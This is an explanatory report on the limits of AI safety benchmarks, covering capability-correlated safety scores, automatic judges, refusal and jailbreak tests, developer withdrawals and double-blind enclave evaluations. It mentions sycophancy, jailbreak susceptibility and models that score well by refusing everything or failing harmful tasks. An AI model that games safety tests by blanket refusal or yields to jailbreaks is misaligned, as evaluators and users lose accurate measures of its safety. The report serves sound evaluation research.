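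#### Tests that can only rule out danger

Dangerous-capability tests measure skills that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. They become stale for a different reason, which is that they are most useful while models fail them. If a model tries an easy test and fails, that is fairly good evidence that it could not give much help, but a pass is ambiguous because a person with the same knowledge would still need materials and practical skill.

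In its early 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic said the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. The tests no longer helped to rule out the level of autonomy at which Anthropic's rules required stronger protections, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

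Once models pass a test, harder questions can make it useful again until models pass those too. After that, testers need slower methods, such as experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a realistic task. A yearly campaign could supply harder questions, but running such experiments every year would be much more difficult.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score can also rise simply because models have become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

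They first ran 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's results into a capability score, the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with every safety score arranged so that higher meant safer, and compared the rankings.

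| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Oversight of AI on long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Matching human preferences | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting misuse | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
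| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the top four safety benchmarks ranked models much as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and hazardous knowledge.

The scoring formula can decide the result. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. On the same questions, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, calibration error, had a correlation of 0.20. Unlike calibration error, the Brier score also rewards getting more answers right.

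A safety property can be important even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should work on problems that more capable models will not solve anyway, not that other problems are unimportant. The correlation also doesn't show that capability caused the higher scores, since companies with the strongest models may also spend the most on safety training. With 26 models, correlations between about −0.39 and 0.39 could be due to chance, so several of the "low" values are uncertain.

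Given these results, a yearly edition of TruthfulQA with new questions would prevent memorisation but still rank models largely by capability. Organisers could publish each model's safety score alongside the average for equally capable models. If a model scores 85 and others of similar capability average 84, its developer has added little to the score beyond what the model's capability would predict.

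#### Later studies

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, widened the comparison to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They dropped four benchmarks because scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems. Among the rest, safety tests meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal, often ranked models quite differently. This held for both older and newer models. Tests of bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to agree more with capability tests than with other tests of the same kind.

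Developers often report accuracy on BBQ, a question-answering test, as their only measure of bias. Desai and colleagues found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their ranking on a reasoning test than to their rankings on other bias tests. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning.

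Good bias tests could still agree only weakly with one another, because "bias" may cover several separate problems and a model could handle one well and another badly. A campaign that chose a single bias test would need to explain which problem that test covered.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, also give conflicting results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, the same model came last at recognising harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's main score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails. A weak model can therefore look safer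 than a more capable successor with the same tendencies.

### The case for a yearly safety campaign

The argument for such a campaign is that it would test AI safety the way WMT tests translation, with new test items each year and every system scored under the same rules. For this to work, organisers must be able to renew the items and judge the answers reliably. They also need the strongest developers to take part, a safe way to publish, and funding from a neutral source.

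#### Renewing the items

PAN's new reasoning task shows that new items can expose weaknesses that developers' own checks miss. In one part, systems had to decide whether a person or an AI had written a solution. The training data were all mathematics, but 84% of the test came from other subjects, mostly business. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a report by the winning team, describes a classifier that scored 0.886 on the team's own validation data and 0.690 on the test. Adding features based on vocabulary raised the validation score by 0.172 but the test score by only 0.009.

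New items can also change what a test measures. In the safety part of the same task, the training examples were in one language and had 40 to 56 reasoning steps, while the test examples covered more than 15 languages and averaged five steps. A low score could mean that a system cannot recognise unsafe reasoning, or that it cannot process short texts in unfamiliar languages. Organisers could distinguish between these explanations by including some test items that resemble the training data.

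A yearly schedule may also be too slow to keep up with new attacks. PAN released its 2026 training data in January, closed software submissions on 7 May and met in late September, according to PAN's *Shared Tasks*. An attack method that appeared in June would have had to wait for the next edition. But without a fixed date, releases can slip. MLCommons planned version 1.0 of its jailbreak test for the first quarter of 2026, with regular updates to follow, and its website still listed the draft version in June.

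Renewal is the best supported of the five premises. Organisers know how to write new hazardous requests, and contests between attackers and defenders produce new test material. In 2025, for example, ELOQUENT's participants supplied disguised AI-generated texts to test the detectors entered at PAN. Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to renew because few experts can write the questions, and the questions themselves may be sensitive.

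#### Judging the answers

Automatic judging is already difficult for search and translation, and rare failures make it harder. Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 12 of 12,000 prompts, a rate of 0.1%. An automatic judge catches all 12 but also wrongly flags 1% of the safe answers, which adds about 120. The reported failure rate is then 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. The same judge would be adequate for a system that fails 20% of the time. As systems become safer, the judge has to become more accurate, or people have to check every flagged answer. MLCommons acknowledges that its jailbreak evaluator makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions.

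A shared judge can also make tests of different things rank models similarly. Desai and colleagues found that they could better predict how similarly two benchmarks ranked models from whether both used a language model as judge than from whether both were meant to measure the same thing.

Sometimes the scoring rule is flawed. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). About 52.7% of its records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this score beats five of the 21 models they tested, although all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy, which averages the results on safe and unsafe records, gives the program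 only 0.5. Refusal tests have a similar weakness, since a model that refuses everything gets full marks. Organisers can correct for this by including harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Some tasks have no practical way to establish the right answer. In SemEval's unlearning task, teams tried to remove sensitive information from a language model without damaging its other abilities. The ideal comparison would be a model trained from the start without that information, but *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) explains that training one would cost too much. The organisers therefore used indirect measures. They counted how many words the model's output shared with the original text, and tested whether outsiders could still tell that the text had been in the training data. The team that came second of 26 had little to gain from criticising these measures, but its paper, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task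 4* (2025), argues that they are not enough to show that a model has really forgotten something.

Current judging is therefore good enough to detect large differences between systems, but not to certify that a system almost never fails.

#### Getting the strongest developers to take part

The best systems at WMT often come from companies that did not enter, and the organisers run them anyway. Organisers of safety benchmarks can do the same with public models, but developers may object. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified for AILuminate but do not appear in the results. The companies had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave their results out. If companies tend to withdraw systems they expect to do badly, the published grades will make the industry look safer than it is.

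Of the 15 systems in the first English results, MLCommons graded four "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". The results included systems from large companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so participation was much better than at many campaigns. The lowest grade went to OLMo, a model from a non-profit institute, which could not have prevented anyone from testing it because the model is fully open.

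More companies may take part if their results are anonymous. MLCommons withheld the names of all 39 systems in its jailbreak results. The results still showed how widespread the problem was, but buyers could not use them to choose a safer product, and no company faced public pressure to improve. Organisers could keep results anonymous for a few months while developers fix the problems, then publish the names.

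Patterns found in a campaign with few entrants are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two kinds of safety across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. The correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Research tasks do not depend on the big companies in the same way. A university team can enter a detector or an unlearning method without owning a leading model. But SemEval limited its unlearning task to models with one and seven billion parameters because most teams had little computing power, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

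#### Publishing safely

Most campaigns publish their test data for others to reuse. SemEval requires its organisers to do this and also to resolve any security concerns about the data. Organisers of a test of knowledge about biological weapons could not easily do both. MLCommons keeps its jailbreak prompts secret to avoid helping attackers.

PAN partly solves the problem of keeping test data secret. In most of its tasks, teams submit their software and the organisers run it on an isolated platform, so no team sees the test data. Some tasks release the data only after the conference. But AI companies will not hand over their best models, so outside testers normally have to reveal their questions to the developer.

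In August 2026 Google tried a way round this, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced. The test used a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the company running the machine cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. One party rents the computer and starts the enclave.
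2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and both sides check it.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews and approves the code that the other wants to run.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the results, and the operator then shuts it down.

The pilot ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, controlled the prompts and judged the answers. In principle, organisers could use the same hidden prompts for several years without any developer learning them, which would give safety testing a progress set.

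The protection was incomplete. Gemini relies on Google's own code, some of which the evaluators could not inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Google's services also signed and checked the report on what software was running. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google more than the full design would require. Encryption added less than 5% in computing overhead, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. Larger models would need many linked machines, a setup Trask and colleagues have not yet tried.

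If a test is kept secret, outsiders also cannot check it for faulty items, as OpenAI and others checked the SWE-bench tests. Later researchers cannot reuse it either.

#### Finding neutral money

Public funders already pay for some safety-related campaigns. The European Commission and the German Research Foundation both support PAN, and neither sells the systems PAN tests. Running existing benchmarks is not very expensive. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors to test 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which comes to several thousand dollars at a few dollars an hour, plus fees for commercial models. Writing new prompts, paying experts to judge answers and negotiating access would cost far more.

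AILuminate depends on industry. MLCommons is a non-profit trade association that relies on sponsors, and the benchmark's working group has included people from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, as well as universities and civil-society groups. Developers' advice is valuable because they know how their systems fail, but they also have an interest in which hazards the test covers and where the grade boundaries are set. Membership does not guarantee openness either, since one of the three omitted systems came from NVIDIA.

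Companies in MLPerf have a reason to catch their competitors' mistakes, but companies in a safety benchmark may all prefer an easier standard. Public funding for writing the prompts and judging the responses would reduce this conflict of interest, even if companies still paid to run their own models.

### Closed testing by governments and developers

Government institutes can meet two of these conditions more easily than a public campaign can, because they have public money and can keep dangerous material secret. Singapore's AI Safety Institute took part in the double-blind pilot with private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean setting, a subject that an international benchmark might well overlook. In an earlier 2024 trial, the UK's institute and Anthropic tested similar technology on GPT-2, a model from 2019, with five rows of data. Both were demonstrations, and neither involved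 a company's most capable model.

However, outsiders learn little from closed tests. An institute may find a serious problem and tell only the developer, and two institutes may test the same model in ways nobody can compare. An institute also depends on the developer to grant access unless the law requires it. Institutes could agree on a shared set of hidden prompts and run it on every major model, which would give their results some of the comparability of a campaign's.

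Developers have the best access to their models. They can test a model before release, examine how it works internally and repeat a test as soon as they fix something. They also decide which tests to run, when a result is good enough and what to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework that includes commitments to outside audits. But it finds that large developers' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who decides.

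Public campaigns could make both kinds of closed testing more reliable by testing the methods they use. For example, many institutes and developers need automatic judges of harmful answers. A campaign could score these judges against human judgments every year on material that is safe to publish, much as TREC's AutoJudge track does for search. An institute that used one of the judges on secret prompts could then publish the judge's measured error rate, along with the model version and the number of prompts. Outsiders could not see the prompts, but they could work out whether the failure rate changed more between models than chance and judging errors would explain.
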